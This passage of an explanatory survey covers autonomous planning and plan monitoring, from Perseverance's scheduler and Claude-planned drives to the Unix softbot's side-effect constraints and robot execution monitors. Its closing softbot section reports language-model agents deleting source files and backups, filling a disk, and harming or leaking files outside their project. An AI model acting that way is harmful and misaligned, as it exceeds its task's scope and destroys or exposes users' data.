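Chien and his colleagues have published running totals for the planner, most recently in a second talk titled *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026).

| | 29 January 2025 | 25 September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans | 257 | 384 | over 400 |
| Sols | 429 | 656 | over 700 |
| Scheduling cycles | 6,917 | 10,688 | – |
| Activities | 7,810 | 11,864 | over 12,000 |
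| Distance driven | 13 km | 17.4 km | over 20 km |

The rover made an average of about 16 schedules per sol, with a range of 5 to 55. By September 2025, it had made nine schedules for every ten activities. Having an operator on Earth approve each one would have brought back the waiting time that the planner was supposed to remove.

No anomaly had forced the team to return to fixed times. The team did so only when the sun came between Earth and Mars and, according to Waldram, during a software update. Waldram counts 25 anomaly reports connected with the new way of working by early 2025. Most were for problems that people caught on the ground, but six involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes three and a half of these failures to heating, one and a half to the planner's software and one to a ground procedure, apparently because one failure had two causes.

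The planner's benefits are harder to measure, because no second rover did the same work at fixed times. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully and added about 7.7% to the planned work. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet...* (2026) reports a gain in scientific productivity of more than 10%. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports a significant reduction in idle time.

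Some of the remaining difficulties were unexpected side effects of satisfying constraints. The battery charges while the rover sleeps, and the planner must not let the charge exceed 99.999%. It prevents this by keeping the computer on, which drains the battery more than diverting the surplus power would.

In another case, switching a heater in the sample-handling arm on or off put extra load on the arm. A nap between two activities might therefore save energy but disturb the arm's force measurements or even damage the arm, so the operators had to force the rover to stay awake. In both cases the schedule satisfied the planner's rules, and people had to recognise the problem themselves.

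### A route drawn from orbit

The onboard planner treats a drive as one activity. It schedules when the drive starts but does not determine where the rover goes. Rover drivers on Earth normally choose where it goes by setting waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, at which the rover begins following new instructions.

Claude set most of the waypoints for Perseverance's drives on 8 and 10 December 2025. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), the model analysed orbital images of Mars and data on the slope of the ground, identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and then produced a continuous path. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second.

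According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, JPL's engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude joined ten-metre segments into a path, then criticised and revised it. It also wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, the format JPL uses for its rovers.

JPL's introduction describes a route made without input from human route planners. That applies to the waypoints Claude produced, but not to all the preparation for either drive. NASA's *Mapping Perseverance's Route With AI* shows that human drivers set the opening stretch of the 10 December drive, using pictures the rover had taken of the ground ahead. The map also shows "keep-in zones", which the rover's self-driving software must stay inside when it chooses a path. According to Anthropic, the drivers also made minor changes to Claude's plans.

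One of these changes concerned a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. Images taken from the ground showed the ripples more clearly, so the drivers divided the route there more precisely than Claude had. JPL writes that the model used the same imagery and data as human planners. That may be true of the orbital data, but the drivers who reviewed the route also had the ground images, which Claude had not seen.

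### What each check could detect

The route went through three checks on Earth and then depended on the rover's monitoring during the drive. Each check used different information, which limited what it could detect about the ripples.

| Check | Information used | Could it locate the ripples precisely? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's own critique | The same orbital images and slope data | Only as far as those images showed them |
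| Simulation | Drive commands and a virtual rover | Only if its terrain data included them |
| Drivers' review | Claude's route and ground-level images | Yes |
| Monitoring during the drive | Images taken by the moving rover | Partly, once the rover was close |

Claude's critique could reveal a contradiction, such as a waypoint inside a boulder field that Claude had already identified, but it couldn't detect a ripple that the orbital images did not show. JPL later sent the rover a map made from the same orbiting camera's images. Each pixel on that map covers 50 centimetres, so it doesn't show much smaller details. A second language model checking the route from the same images would have had the same limit.

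JPL and Anthropic give different accounts of what the simulation checked. JPL says engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin" of the rover to check that they were compatible with the flight software, and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. Anthropic says the simulation modelled over 500,000 variables to check the rover's projected positions and predict hazards along the route. If JPL's description is complete, the simulation showed that the rover could execute the commands, but not necessarily that the ground was safe. Even a simulation that predicts hazards depends on its terrain data, so it would not reveal sand missing from the map, however many variables it modelled.

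The drivers caught the problem because they had better information. Given the same pictures, Claude might have drawn the same line as the drivers, so the episode does not show that people reason about terrain better than Claude. It is also unknown whether the rover would have had trouble on Claude's original line.

During the drive, the rover's AutoNav software chose the exact path between waypoints. AutoNav takes pictures while the rover moves, maps hazards in three dimensions and steers around them. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that AutoNav has evaluated the terrain on more than 90% of the rover's total distance, which reached 45.22 kilometres on 11 October 2026. AutoNav was also able to steer around obstacles on about 75% of the distance driven up to 11 December 2025, according to figures in *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma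 and colleagues, 2026).

AutoNav therefore plans paths as well as checking them. It can correct a waypoint path that passes too close to a rock, but its view ahead is too short for it to replace the route planned from orbital images.

Sand is harder for AutoNav because it can look flat and still give way. The rover detects slip by comparing successive pictures to measure how far it has actually moved. If its wheels turn far enough to cover 10 metres but it advances only 4, the slip is 60%. The rover stops when slip exceeds a limit, but by then its wheels are already in the sand. The Spirit rover became permanently stuck in a sand trap in 2009.

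The picture comparison can fail too. Late in 2024, Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that the method failed 34 times, 42% of its failures in the mission up to December 2025. For one drive, the drivers switched off the usual response to such failures and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. Software could enforce either limit, but the drivers chose the looser one for this ground. They judged it safe because the ground was firm and the rover is designed to be able to free itself after its wheels have turned through 20 metres without progress.

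### How much two drives can show

The drives show that a language model can produce waypoints that, after simulation and small corrections, are good enough for a rover on Mars. Two drives are little evidence of how often its routes would fail. If one route in five led to a failed drive, two successes in a row would still happen 64% of the time. The rover also drove the corrected routes with AutoNav running, so the drives' success can't be credited to Claude's waypoints alone.

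Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers estimate Claude could halve route-planning time. This is plausible, since drawing a route takes longer than making a few changes to one. But the saving depends on how carefully the drivers continue to review the routes. If they reviewed routes less carefully after a run of good ones, they would save more time but be less likely to notice the next corridor with sand on both sides.

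The designers of Perseverance's onboard planner wrote all its rules, tested them separately and proved that the planner terminates, so that the rover could use its schedules without approval. No comparable proof exists for Claude's routes, so the engineers checked each one. This was practical because a drive needs only one route and the planning takes place on Earth. The same approach would be hard to use for a rover that had to choose new long-distance routes while out of contact.

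Engineers could learn more with less effort by having Claude plan routes for hundreds of past drives from the orbital images available at the time, then comparing the results with pictures the rover later took from the ground. The Earth Observing One team similarly gave CASPER old observation requests. Agreement with the human route should not be the only test, because human drivers can misjudge terrain. On the climb out of Jezero Crater, they expected an easy passage up a slope called Summerland Trail because it looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. But the soil gave the wheels very little grip, several drives stopped early, and the drivers had to find a rockier way up.

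## The Unix softbot and plans with harmful side effects

In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built a planning program for Unix file systems and the early internet, which nobody could map completely. They called it a softbot, short for "software robot", and named the first one Rodney. In *From AI Methodology to Internet Startup*, Etzioni recalls launching the project in 1991 in response to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wanted AI research to use only physical robots.

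Rodney's actions were Unix commands. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) had described more than forty of them by their preconditions and effects. Some, such as "compress", changed files, while others, such as "ls", only gathered information. A user might ask Rodney to compress, at midnight, all files over 10 megabytes that nobody had changed for a week. The planner could not have all the relevant facts in advance, so it alternated between planning and execution. It might list a directory with "ls", read the result and then plan the next steps.

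A planner asked to find something may satisfy the goal by changing the world instead. If the goal is to find a file named "core-dump", Rodney could rename the user's paper "core-dump", and if the next step is to delete the file of that name, this would destroy the paper. Etzioni and colleagues therefore gave Rodney a separate kind of goal, "find-out", which the planner had to achieve without changing the fact in question. A "hands-off" goal forbade changing a fact at all, and could stop Rodney from deleting any file.

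### Where "not listed" means "not there"

A classical planner treats every unlisted fact as false. Rodney could not do this, because a file missing from its records might still exist. But if a program treats every unlisted fact as unknown, it can never confirm that it has write-protected all the files in a directory.

Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, solved this problem with local closed-world knowledge, a record of where the program's information is complete. Their planner, XII, kept one database of facts and another of such records. The command "ls -a" lists every file in a directory, so after running it in the directory /tex, the program recorded

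LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))

which means that if any file f is in /tex, the database of facts includes it. To decide whether a fact was true, XII went through three steps:

1. If the fact is in the database, return its recorded value.
2. Otherwise, if a completeness record covers it, return "false".
3. Otherwise, return "unknown".

Suppose the listing of /tex shows only "paper.tex" and "proofs.tex". XII can then conclude that "notes.tex" is not in /tex, but it cannot determine whether the file is in a directory it has not listed.

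The program's own actions can preserve or destroy such knowledge. Suppose XII has the names and lengths of all the files in /tex.

| Next action | Are the names still complete? | Are the lengths still complete? |
|---|---|---|
| Move "proofs.tex" out of /tex | yes | yes |
| Compress "paper.tex" | yes | no, because its new length is unknown |
| Move another file into /tex | yes | only if XII has that file's length |

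On 22 file-handling problems, nine of them unsolvable, the softbot executed 55 steps with the records and 724 without them. The records also cut processor time from 966 seconds to 109. Without the records, the softbot kept repeating searches that could not reveal anything new, and it reached the time limit on eight problems.

A completeness record goes out of date if another user adds a file after the listing. XII assumed that no such hidden changes occurred, but the softbot relaxed this assumption by giving its records expiry times. *Knowing When to Yield* (2026) similarly uses complete listings in a text-based simulation, where an agent concludes that an object is not in a container only after opening the container and receiving a complete list of its contents.

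### A valid way to free disk space

Suppose a user asks the softbot to bring disk use below 90%. One plan deletes the only copy of the user's paper. VAL would accept this plan, because the file exists when the delete command "rm" runs and the disk is below 90% full at the end. Etzioni and Weld (1994) conclude in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* that a sound planner is not enough, since many valid plans may reach the same goal with different side effects.

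Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, proposed two kinds of constraint that apply whatever the goal is. (The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being.) The stricter kind, "dont-disturb", covers conditions that no action may violate. For the disk, it could be

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

which requires every f to be on a backup tape or still to exist as a file. Let W₀ be the initial state and Wⱼ the state after action j. A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if, for every f and every j,

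C(f) true in W₀ ⟹ C(f) true in Wⱼ

Because of the comparison with W₀, the softbot must avoid causing new violations but need not correct old ones. For example, if the rule is that a user's files must be private and one is already public, the softbot may leave it public. The comparison also means that the constraints can never contradict one another, since doing nothing satisfies them all.

The second kind, "restore", compares only the first and last states. Under restore(compressed(f)), the softbot may uncompress old mail to search it but must compress it again before finishing. Weld and Etzioni ranked dont-disturb above the user's goal and restore below it, so the softbot should refuse to free disk space if the only way is to delete files that have no backup, but should carry out a request that unavoidably leaves a file uncompressed.

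### Constraints inside the search

Weld and Etzioni's planner tests each action's effects against every dont-disturb constraint before adding the action to a plan. The test returns the conditions under which an effect would violate the constraint. For "rm paper.tex", the condition is that the paper is not on tape. The planner then has four options.

| Option | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
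| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Deleting a temporary file that the plan itself created |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, which the planner can make false | Making sure that a moved file won't overwrite another of the same name |
| Evade | The planner can satisfy the constraint in another way | Copying the paper to tape before deleting it |
| Refuse | Always | Looking for another way to free space |

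The planner cannot disavow deleting the paper, because the paper existed at the start, and it cannot confront the threat, because "rm" deletes the paper unconditionally. It must therefore back up the paper or leave it alone.

The planner considers restore constraints only after it has found a safe plan for the user's goal. It then adds a clean-up goal for each condition the plan has upset, and drops any clean-up goal it can't achieve. If two actions would serve the user's goal and only one of them does lasting damage, the planner may choose the damaging one, and it doesn't reconsider that choice during clean-up. Weld and Etzioni expected this to be rare in file systems, where most commands have an inverse.

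A validator could apply the same constraints to a finished plan. They depend only on the goal and the states W₀ to Wₙ, which VAL computes anyway, so with the same model the verdict would be the same. But the planner could propose many harmful plans before a safe one. Suppose the softbot must delete three of twelve equally large files, only four of the files are on tape, and the tape drive is broken. Only 4 of the 220 ways to choose three files are safe, so a planner that ignores the constraint could have 216 plans rejected before it finds a safe one. A planner that checks the constraint during its search rules out each of the eight unsafe files the first time it considers deleting that file.

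Feedback can close most of this gap. If the validator identifies an unsafe file with each rejection and the planner never proposes that file again, there can be at most eight rejections. But the planner is then learning the constraint from the validator, one file at a time, and using it in its search.

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) compared methods that only discard states that violate a condition during search with methods that recognise earlier when a violation has become unavoidable. The earlier detection often worked better.

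Another reason to use constraints during planning was that the softbot executed commands before its plan was complete, so a validator would have had no finished plan to examine. A separate program could still have tested each command just before execution, but by then the softbot might already have taken steps towards a goal it could not reach safely.

Weld and Etzioni had not implemented these ideas when they published them. Their method also assumes complete information about the initial state, which the softbot lacked. For example, a planner might have a rule against deleting files that somebody is using. If it treats unlisted facts as false, it will delete any file for which it has no record of a user. With local closed-world knowledge, it could conclude that nobody is using a file only after obtaining a complete list of the files in use.

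### What other agents can still do

Someone has to write each dont-disturb constraint, and nobody can think of everything worth protecting. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, tried a more general measure in 2022: a side effect is harmful if it stops another agent from reaching a goal it could have reached before. For a plan π, the score is

score(π) = Σ w(g, i) × [agent i can no longer reach goal g after π]

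where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The sum covers a list of possible goals and agents. The weight w can be the probability that agent i will want g next. Deleting a student's thesis, for example, would count as harmful because the student could no longer print it.

In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals, for a score of 3. The truck can clean up to three squares, and cleaning the right ones reduces the score to 1.

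Klassen and colleagues find such plans by extending the planning problem. Once the truck has arrived, the other agents try in turn to reach their goals from the state it has left, and each goal they give up adds a cost. An ordinary cost-minimising planner can solve this extended problem. In tests on 12 problems, ordinary planning took at most half a second but blocked at least one goal in five, although three of the five were versions of the same problem. The new method blocked a goal only in the truck problem, but planning took between 14 and 97 seconds. Weld and Etzioni had chosen fixed constraints partly to avoid this kind of optimisation.

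A simpler approach is to change as few facts as possible, but this can put other goals out of reach. In a problem about painting floor tiles, it cut the number of unrequested changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable.

Under this measure, a separate checker would also have to solve a planning problem. VAL can test a dont-disturb constraint by simulating the plan, but checking whether the beaver can still reach the tree requires searching for a route. Checking is easier if the other agent already has a plan. Klassen and colleagues use regression to test whether that plan still works, much as PLANEX tested its kernels. This standard is stricter, because it counts the plan's failure as a side effect even if the raccoon could reach the fountain by another route.

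### Harms that nobody listed

All these methods protect only what the model can describe. If a nightly program needs a file but the model has no fact for this, the softbot can copy the file to tape and delete it without violating any constraint, and the program will fail. The model can also be wrong about a fact it contains, for instance if the backup tape is unreadable. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider incomplete models inevitable. Klassen and colleagues concede that their method can't protect a vase unless the model can represent that the vase is broken, and that a robot preserving the listed goals might disrupt other goals more.

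*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) discusses several replies, one of which is to use richer models. People who write a model by hand usually include only what the task requires, whereas a general model learned from data might include vases and much else that the user never thought to mention. This would help with unlisted harms, but users unfamiliar with such a model would be more likely to leave something important out of their goals.

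A planner can also prompt the user to specify which facts it may change, but again only facts in the model. Offering the user several plans is more promising, because the user may recognise a consequence that is missing from the model. But this takes time, and a user who sees only a list of commands may miss the consequence too.

Klassen and colleagues also suggest that execution monitors should track side effects as well as progress towards the goal. A monitor with suitable sensors could detect a change that the model failed to predict, but only after it had happened, so it could not prevent the deletion of the only copy of a paper.

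Language-model agents now do much of what the softbot was meant to do, often with less information about their actions. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software tools, lets a developer label a tool "read-only" or "destructive". *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that these labels are only advisory and cites a census of 98,291 tools that found them too coarse to describe what a call does. The labels don't distinguish deleting a file that has a backup from deleting one that doesn't.

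*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes an agent that noticed it had about 398 megabytes of disk space left and then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) found that harmless requests for a "clean" or "tidy" result could lead agents to delete source files and backups. Weld and Etzioni used "tidy" differently, for an agent that obeyed its restore constraints by putting things back as they were.

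*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and demonstrated exploits in which agents harmed files. Deletions made up 39%, overwriting and other writes 44%, and leaks of passwords, keys or other secrets the remaining 17%. In 42% of the reports, the agent caused harm outside the project it was working on. Keeping old versions of every file would make many of these harms reversible, including ones nobody had listed or modelled, but it would not help with the leaks.

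## Drones and service robots that monitor their own plans

A robot's sensors are less dependable than the "ls" command, which the softbot could rely on to list every file in a directory. A contact sensor may briefly read "nothing attached" while a crate hangs safely from the robot's magnet, and a monitor that acted on every reading would interrupt the delivery needlessly. Researchers at Linköping University in Sweden worked on this problem with an unmanned helicopter, a modified Yamaha RMAX 3.6 metres long. *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems* (Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz, 2009) describes their test case, a rescue operation after a tsunami in which helicopters were to bring crates of food and medicine to injured people, lifting the crates with a winch and an electromagnet.

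### A crate that must stay attached

Once a helicopter has picked up a crate, the crate should stay attached until delivery. This requirement covers a stretch of time, so the Linköping team wrote it in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic:

- "always p" means that p is true now and at every later moment.
- "eventually[0, 200] p" means that p is true at some moment in the next 200 milliseconds.
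- "p until q" means that q becomes true at some point and p stays true until then.

A simple version of the condition uses altitude. If helicopters always attach and release crates below 4 metres and fly above 7, a crate still attached at 7 metres must remain attached until the helicopter descends to 4. But this condition misses a crate that falls off at 5 metres on the way up. The monitor also stops checking if the helicopter briefly descends to 4 metres for some other reason.

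Doherty and colleagues therefore tied conditions to the actions of the plan. The condition for picking up a crate is

executing attach until[0, 5000] (attached until executing detach)

The crate must become attached to the helicopter within 5 seconds, while the pick-up is running, and stay attached until the helicopter starts to release it. The planner specifies which helicopter and crate the condition applies to, and the executive passes the condition to the monitor just before the pick-up begins. The executive also records which action is running, so the monitor can distinguish a deliberate release from an accidental drop.

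### Five readings

After each reading, the monitor rewrites the condition to cover only what must still happen, so it never has to go back over old readings. This is called formula progression. If the condition becomes "false", the plan has violated it whatever happens next. If it becomes "true", the monitor can stop checking it.

To allow for brief sensor errors, the designer can replace "attached" with "eventually[0, 200] attached". In mid-flight the condition is then

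always eventually[0, 200] attached

Suppose a reading arrives every 100 milliseconds and the sensor fails twice in a row.

| Time | Reading | What must still happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | attached | the original condition |
| 100 ms | not attached | the original condition, and "attached" by 300 ms |
| 200 ms | not attached | the original condition, and "attached" by 300 ms |
| 300 ms | attached | the original condition |
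| 400 ms | attached | the original condition |

The second bad reading sets another deadline, at 400 milliseconds, but the monitor can drop it because the earlier deadline is stricter. Without the allowance, the monitor would have raised a false alarm at 100 milliseconds. If the reading at 300 milliseconds had also been "not attached", the condition would have become false and an alarm would have been justified.

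The allowance delays real alarms too. A crate that came loose just after the first reading would have fallen about 44 centimetres by the time of the alarm. With an allowance of one second, it would have fallen almost 6 metres, most of the way down from a flight altitude of 7 metres. The condition also tolerates a sensor that keeps flickering, because one good reading every 200 milliseconds satisfies it. Doherty and colleagues suggest a stricter form, in which an unbroken period of good readings must begin within a set time.

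Progression takes little computation. The helicopter's 1.4-gigahertz computer could process about 2,500 conditions of this form between two readings, even with the least favourable sequence of readings. The rescue missions needed a few dozen at most. Collecting and interpreting the sensor data was more likely to be the bottleneck.

After a violation, the helicopter cancels its plan, hovers, and runs a recovery procedure if the condition has one. If it failed to take off with a heavy load, for example, the procedure can lower the assumed limit on how many crates it can lift. The planner then makes a new plan. The procedure can also count failed attempts and call a person, which avoids PLANEX's problem of repeating the same action forever.

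The winch and electromagnet were not ready in 2009, so the team had tested only the conditions about flying on the real helicopter. Those tests produced few failures to detect. They tested the crate conditions in simulation by dropping crates on purpose. The simulator could also supply the exact place a crate had rolled to, whereas a real helicopter would have to find the crate before it could plan again.

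### What to monitor

A monitor could compare each prediction with the corresponding observation, but most differences are harmless. For example, if the planner predicted that a drone would be at an altitude of 5 metres and the measured altitude is 4.984 metres, the mission can continue.

| What the monitor checks | Cost of sensing | Faults it misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every predicted effect | High, and higher with a richer model | Changes that the model does not predict | Many, because harmless differences count |
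| Facts that the rest of the plan needs | Lower | Harm to anything the plan does not need | Fewer, mostly from bad readings |
| Conditions that a designer selects | As high as the designer accepts | Also whatever the designer overlooked | Depends on the limits and time allowances |

PLANEX used triangle tables to check the conditions that the rest of the plan needs. *Explainable Robotic Plan Execution Monitoring under Partial Observability* (Coruhlu, 2021) similarly treats a discrepancy as relevant only if it affects whether the rest of the plan is valid. When a drone carries a crate, the plan next needs the crate to be attached at the release, perhaps several minutes after the pick-up, so a monitor that checks only the next action would not detect a lost crate until the drone reached the destination. The Linköping software can analyse the plan, link the pick-up to the release and generate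 a condition that the crate must stay attached for the whole interval.

Doherty and colleagues nevertheless let the designer mark which generated conditions to use. Some facts take a lot of resources to observe, and observing them can interfere with the mission, for instance if the helicopter has to take special actions to get a view. Letting the designer choose reduces these problems, but it also limits the monitor to faults that somebody thought worth checking.

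Tolerating delays also makes failures harder to detect. *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics* (Konečný, Stock and colleagues, 2014) gives the monitor a separate model of how actions unfold in time. If the model requires the robot to be holding the mug before the grasping action ends, the monitor soon detects a missed grasp. If the model allows the effect to appear at any time afterwards, slow sensors no longer cause false alarms, but the monitor can never conclude that the grasp has failed.

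Many recent robots have no such check. They run a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) describes a robot that failed to grasp a bowl but still moved its empty gripper to the plate. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (2026) adds a monitor to models that both choose movements and predict the future. The monitor compares observations with those predictions, looks for deviations that break the task, and turns them into corrective instructions. This reduced failures in two sets of simulated tasks without changing the policy.

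### An oven in the living room

Some facts that a plan depends on are hard to observe directly. For example, a robot sent to the living room may have followed its map to the wrong room, and no sensor directly detects which room it is in. But if the robot recognises an oven, it can use general knowledge about homes to infer that it is probably in the kitchen. Roboticists call this semantic monitoring.

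In its strict logical form, the method can confirm the robot's expectation, contradict it, or return "unknown". Suppose the robot expects to be in a living room, which its knowledge base defines as a room with a sofa and no oven. Seeing an oven contradicts the expectation, while seeing a sofa and the whole room without an oven confirms it. If the robot has seen only a bare corner, the result is "unknown", and it should look around further. Treating the unseen sofa as absent would be making the closed-world assumption again, and would cause a false alarm in almost every room the robot entered.

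Vision programs also make mistakes, so a monitor may need probabilities. As an illustration, say the robot's navigation gives a 90% chance that it is in the living room and 10% that it is in the kitchen. The vision program reports an oven in 80% of kitchens and, wrongly, in 5% of living rooms. After such a report, the probability of the kitchen is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

This is a good reason to look again but a weak reason to abandon the plan. Suppose the program then reports a sofa, which it does in 70% of living rooms and 5% of kitchens. If the two reports are independent given the room, the probability that the room is the kitchen falls to 11%. The calculation still depends on what homes are usually like, and both versions would fail in a flat where the kitchen and living room share one space.

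Indirect evidence helps with actions as well. Konečný and colleagues point out that a camera may not reliably show whether a robot is holding a mug, but a gripper that cannot close completely must be holding something. If this signal never appears, the robot missed the mug, and if it appears but then disappears before the action ends, the robot dropped it. The signal does not identify the object, so it would be the same if the robot had picked up a vase instead.

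Knowledge about kinds of objects can also prevent unnecessary failures. A planner usually selects a particular mug before the robot has seen the counter, so the plan fails if somebody has taken that mug, even if there is another one on the counter. Konečný and colleagues replace the specific mug in the plan with a placeholder, and the monitor selects an actual mug when the robot arrives.

When part of the state is hidden, the monitor has to infer it. Coruhlu's monitor predicts the facts it cannot observe and looks for broken robot parts that would explain a discrepancy, much as Livingstone did. Later observations can overturn an earlier diagnosis, so a robot doesn't have to keep planning around a part it misdiagnosed as broken.

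### Victims that are not in the database

A planner can use a placeholder for one of several mugs only if it already knows there are mugs on the counter. In search and rescue, a planner may not know whether there is anybody to rescue. In *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*, Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues sent a robot down a corridor. It had to reach the far end by a deadline and report injured people in the rooms along the way, but it initially knew of no rooms or people.

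A classical planner can't plan to report a person who is not in its list of objects. The researchers therefore introduced open-world quantified goals, which describe what kind of object may turn up, where to look for it and what to do about it. For each newly discovered room, the software works as follows:

1. The laser range-finder detects a doorway, and the software adds the door, a room behind it and the connecting paths to the planner's description.
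2. It adds an imaginary injured person in that room, with a reward of 100 for reporting them.
3. The planner weighs the reward against the cost of the detour and the deadline.
4. If the detour is worthwhile, the robot carries out the plan as far as the action of looking for people.
5. Once it has looked, the software removes the imaginary person, and the planner continues with whatever the robot found.

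The planner still assumes a closed world at every step. The software gives it an optimistic world model and corrects that model after each observation.

In 16 test runs, a green box stood for a victim and a blue one for a healthy person. Eight runs had a deadline that left time for only one room. The robot entered the first room in six of them and skipped it in the two where reporting was optional and earned no reward. The runs show that the planner could balance its goals sensibly, but 16 runs with easily recognised boxes are not enough to show how well the robot would find people.

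Continuously sensing for everything would have taken too many resources, so the planner kept an "attend list" of things worth reporting, such as doorways. A victim behind a collapsed wall with no doorway would not have triggered a new plan. The planner did not need to know the individual people and rooms in advance, but someone had to supply the concepts of person, room and door.

In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to supply more of this knowledge. A robot asked for a heated chicken burger may not know where the burger is, whether it contains chicken, or what a button on the microwave does. The language model proposes an answer to each question, which the planner treats as a hypothesis. The planner then adds actions to test these hypotheses, such as opening the fridge or picking something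 up for a closer look.

These tests are meant to prevent what Xiao and colleagues call silent failures. If the robot assumed that a beef burger was chicken, it could fetch, heat and serve it without any action going wrong, and a monitor that checked only the actions would find no discrepancy. The added test would catch the mistake if the vision-language model making the check could recognise the meat. But the software derives its hypotheses from information that the goal requires and the planning model lacks, so if the user forgot to mention a nut allergy, nothing would prompt the robot to look for nuts.

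### The qualification problem

Even when every object is known, an action can fail for reasons that its description leaves out. To lift a crate, the helicopter needs a working magnet and a crate with a steel surface. The lift also fails if the crate is frozen to the ground, tied to a post or full of water, or if someone is sitting on it. No finite list of preconditions covers everything that could prevent an action from working, which the computer scientist John McCarthy called the qualification problem.

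Adding preconditions also increases the information a planner needs. If a crate must be "not frozen to the ground" before it can be lifted, the helicopter would have to inspect every crate or assume that none are frozen. Modellers therefore leave out most unlikely obstacles and accept that some plans will fail.

Monitoring an action's effect can catch failures whose causes nobody listed in advance. One of the Linköping conditions requires a crate to become attached within 5 seconds and remain attached for at least one second. It catches the failure whether the magnet is dead, the crate is wooden or the crate slips off at once. Time limits are even more general because they cover every possible cause of delay, but they detect the failure late and don't indicate its cause.

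Recovery is harder when an alarm doesn't identify the cause of a failure. If the magnet has failed, the helicopter should go home, but if the crate is wooden, it should try another crate. Both problems raise the same alarm, so a planner with no further information might send the helicopter back to the same crate.

### Long runs and listed faults

Faults like these accumulate when a robot works for weeks. In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) report placing mobile robots in security and care sites, where the robots worked autonomously for 104 days and travelled 116 kilometres over four deployments. These totals show that robots can keep going in buildings where people live and work, but they don't measure how many faults went unnoticed. *Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* reports, however, that robots rarely have good means of examining their own failures,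 and that technicians need considerable skill to diagnose them by hand.

Bohne and Kisliuk, in *Execution Monitoring for Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robots in Outdoor Scenarios*, divide the problems of such robots into those that a robot solves, those that it recognises and reports to a person, and those that it never recognises. If their crop-inspection robot has too little battery to finish its plan but enough to get home, it recharges and continues. If it can't get home, it calls the operator and shuts down. For other problems, simple remedies such as waiting, restarting a component or moving slightly and trying again often worked.

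The monitor was tested in ten simulated five-hour runs, with a new fault roughly every 21 minutes. Eight runs finished, and the other two ended early because the robot could not dock with its charger, which the monitor correctly reported. On average, the monitor responded as expected to 96% of the faults. Its errors were a few false alarms about the robot's position and two failures to detect that the robot's wheel measurements disagreed with satellite positioning.

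The 96% figure needs careful interpretation. The averages probably exclude the two failed runs, because 13.75 faults per run gives a whole number of faults over eight runs but not over ten. Bohne and Kisliuk also injected only faults for which they had written a monitor, so the result is good evidence that the monitors work, but it can't show how many other problems a robot would meet in a real field. They had not yet tested the system on the physical robot.

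### Changing the model after a failure

If a plan fails because the model is wrong, planning again with the same model may lead to the same failure. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) therefore distinguishes feedback that changes the plan from feedback that also changes the model used to make it.

*SCOPE* does the latter for simulated household tasks. A vision-language model, which accepts images and text, writes the scene's objects and facts in a PDDL problem file and proposes a plan. A validator checks the plan, the simulator carries it out, and the model corrects the plan or the file after a failure. For example, if the robot can't pick up an object that the file lists as "grabbable", the model can remove that fact.

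Validation and execution correct different mistakes. If "grabbable" is missing from the file, the model can pass validation by adding it, whether or not it is true, just as it could add a road that is actually closed. Execution tests whether the fact is true, though it may not show why an action failed.

| Feedback in the household simulator | Files from which a classical planner could make a plan | Relevant facts recovered | Goal conditions achieved |
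|---|---|---|---|
| Execution only | 80% | 56% | 82% |
| Validator only | 87% | 57% | 80% |
| Both | 93% | 63% | 82% |

Using both clearly improved the files but hardly changed the task results. The table also shows that a file can be good enough for planning even when it lacks more than a third of the relevant facts.

The benefit was greater when new kinds of task kept arriving. In simple scenes that did not change by themselves, a rival system with a classical planner completed 90% of tasks and SCOPE completed 88%. When tasks required actions missing from the initial description, the rival fell to 56%, while SCOPE stayed at 88%. All the systems used GPT-4o, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute scores. SCOPE depended on a simulator that returned explicit error messages such as "not found" or "not reachable", whereas a real robot would have to infer such errors from its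 sensors.

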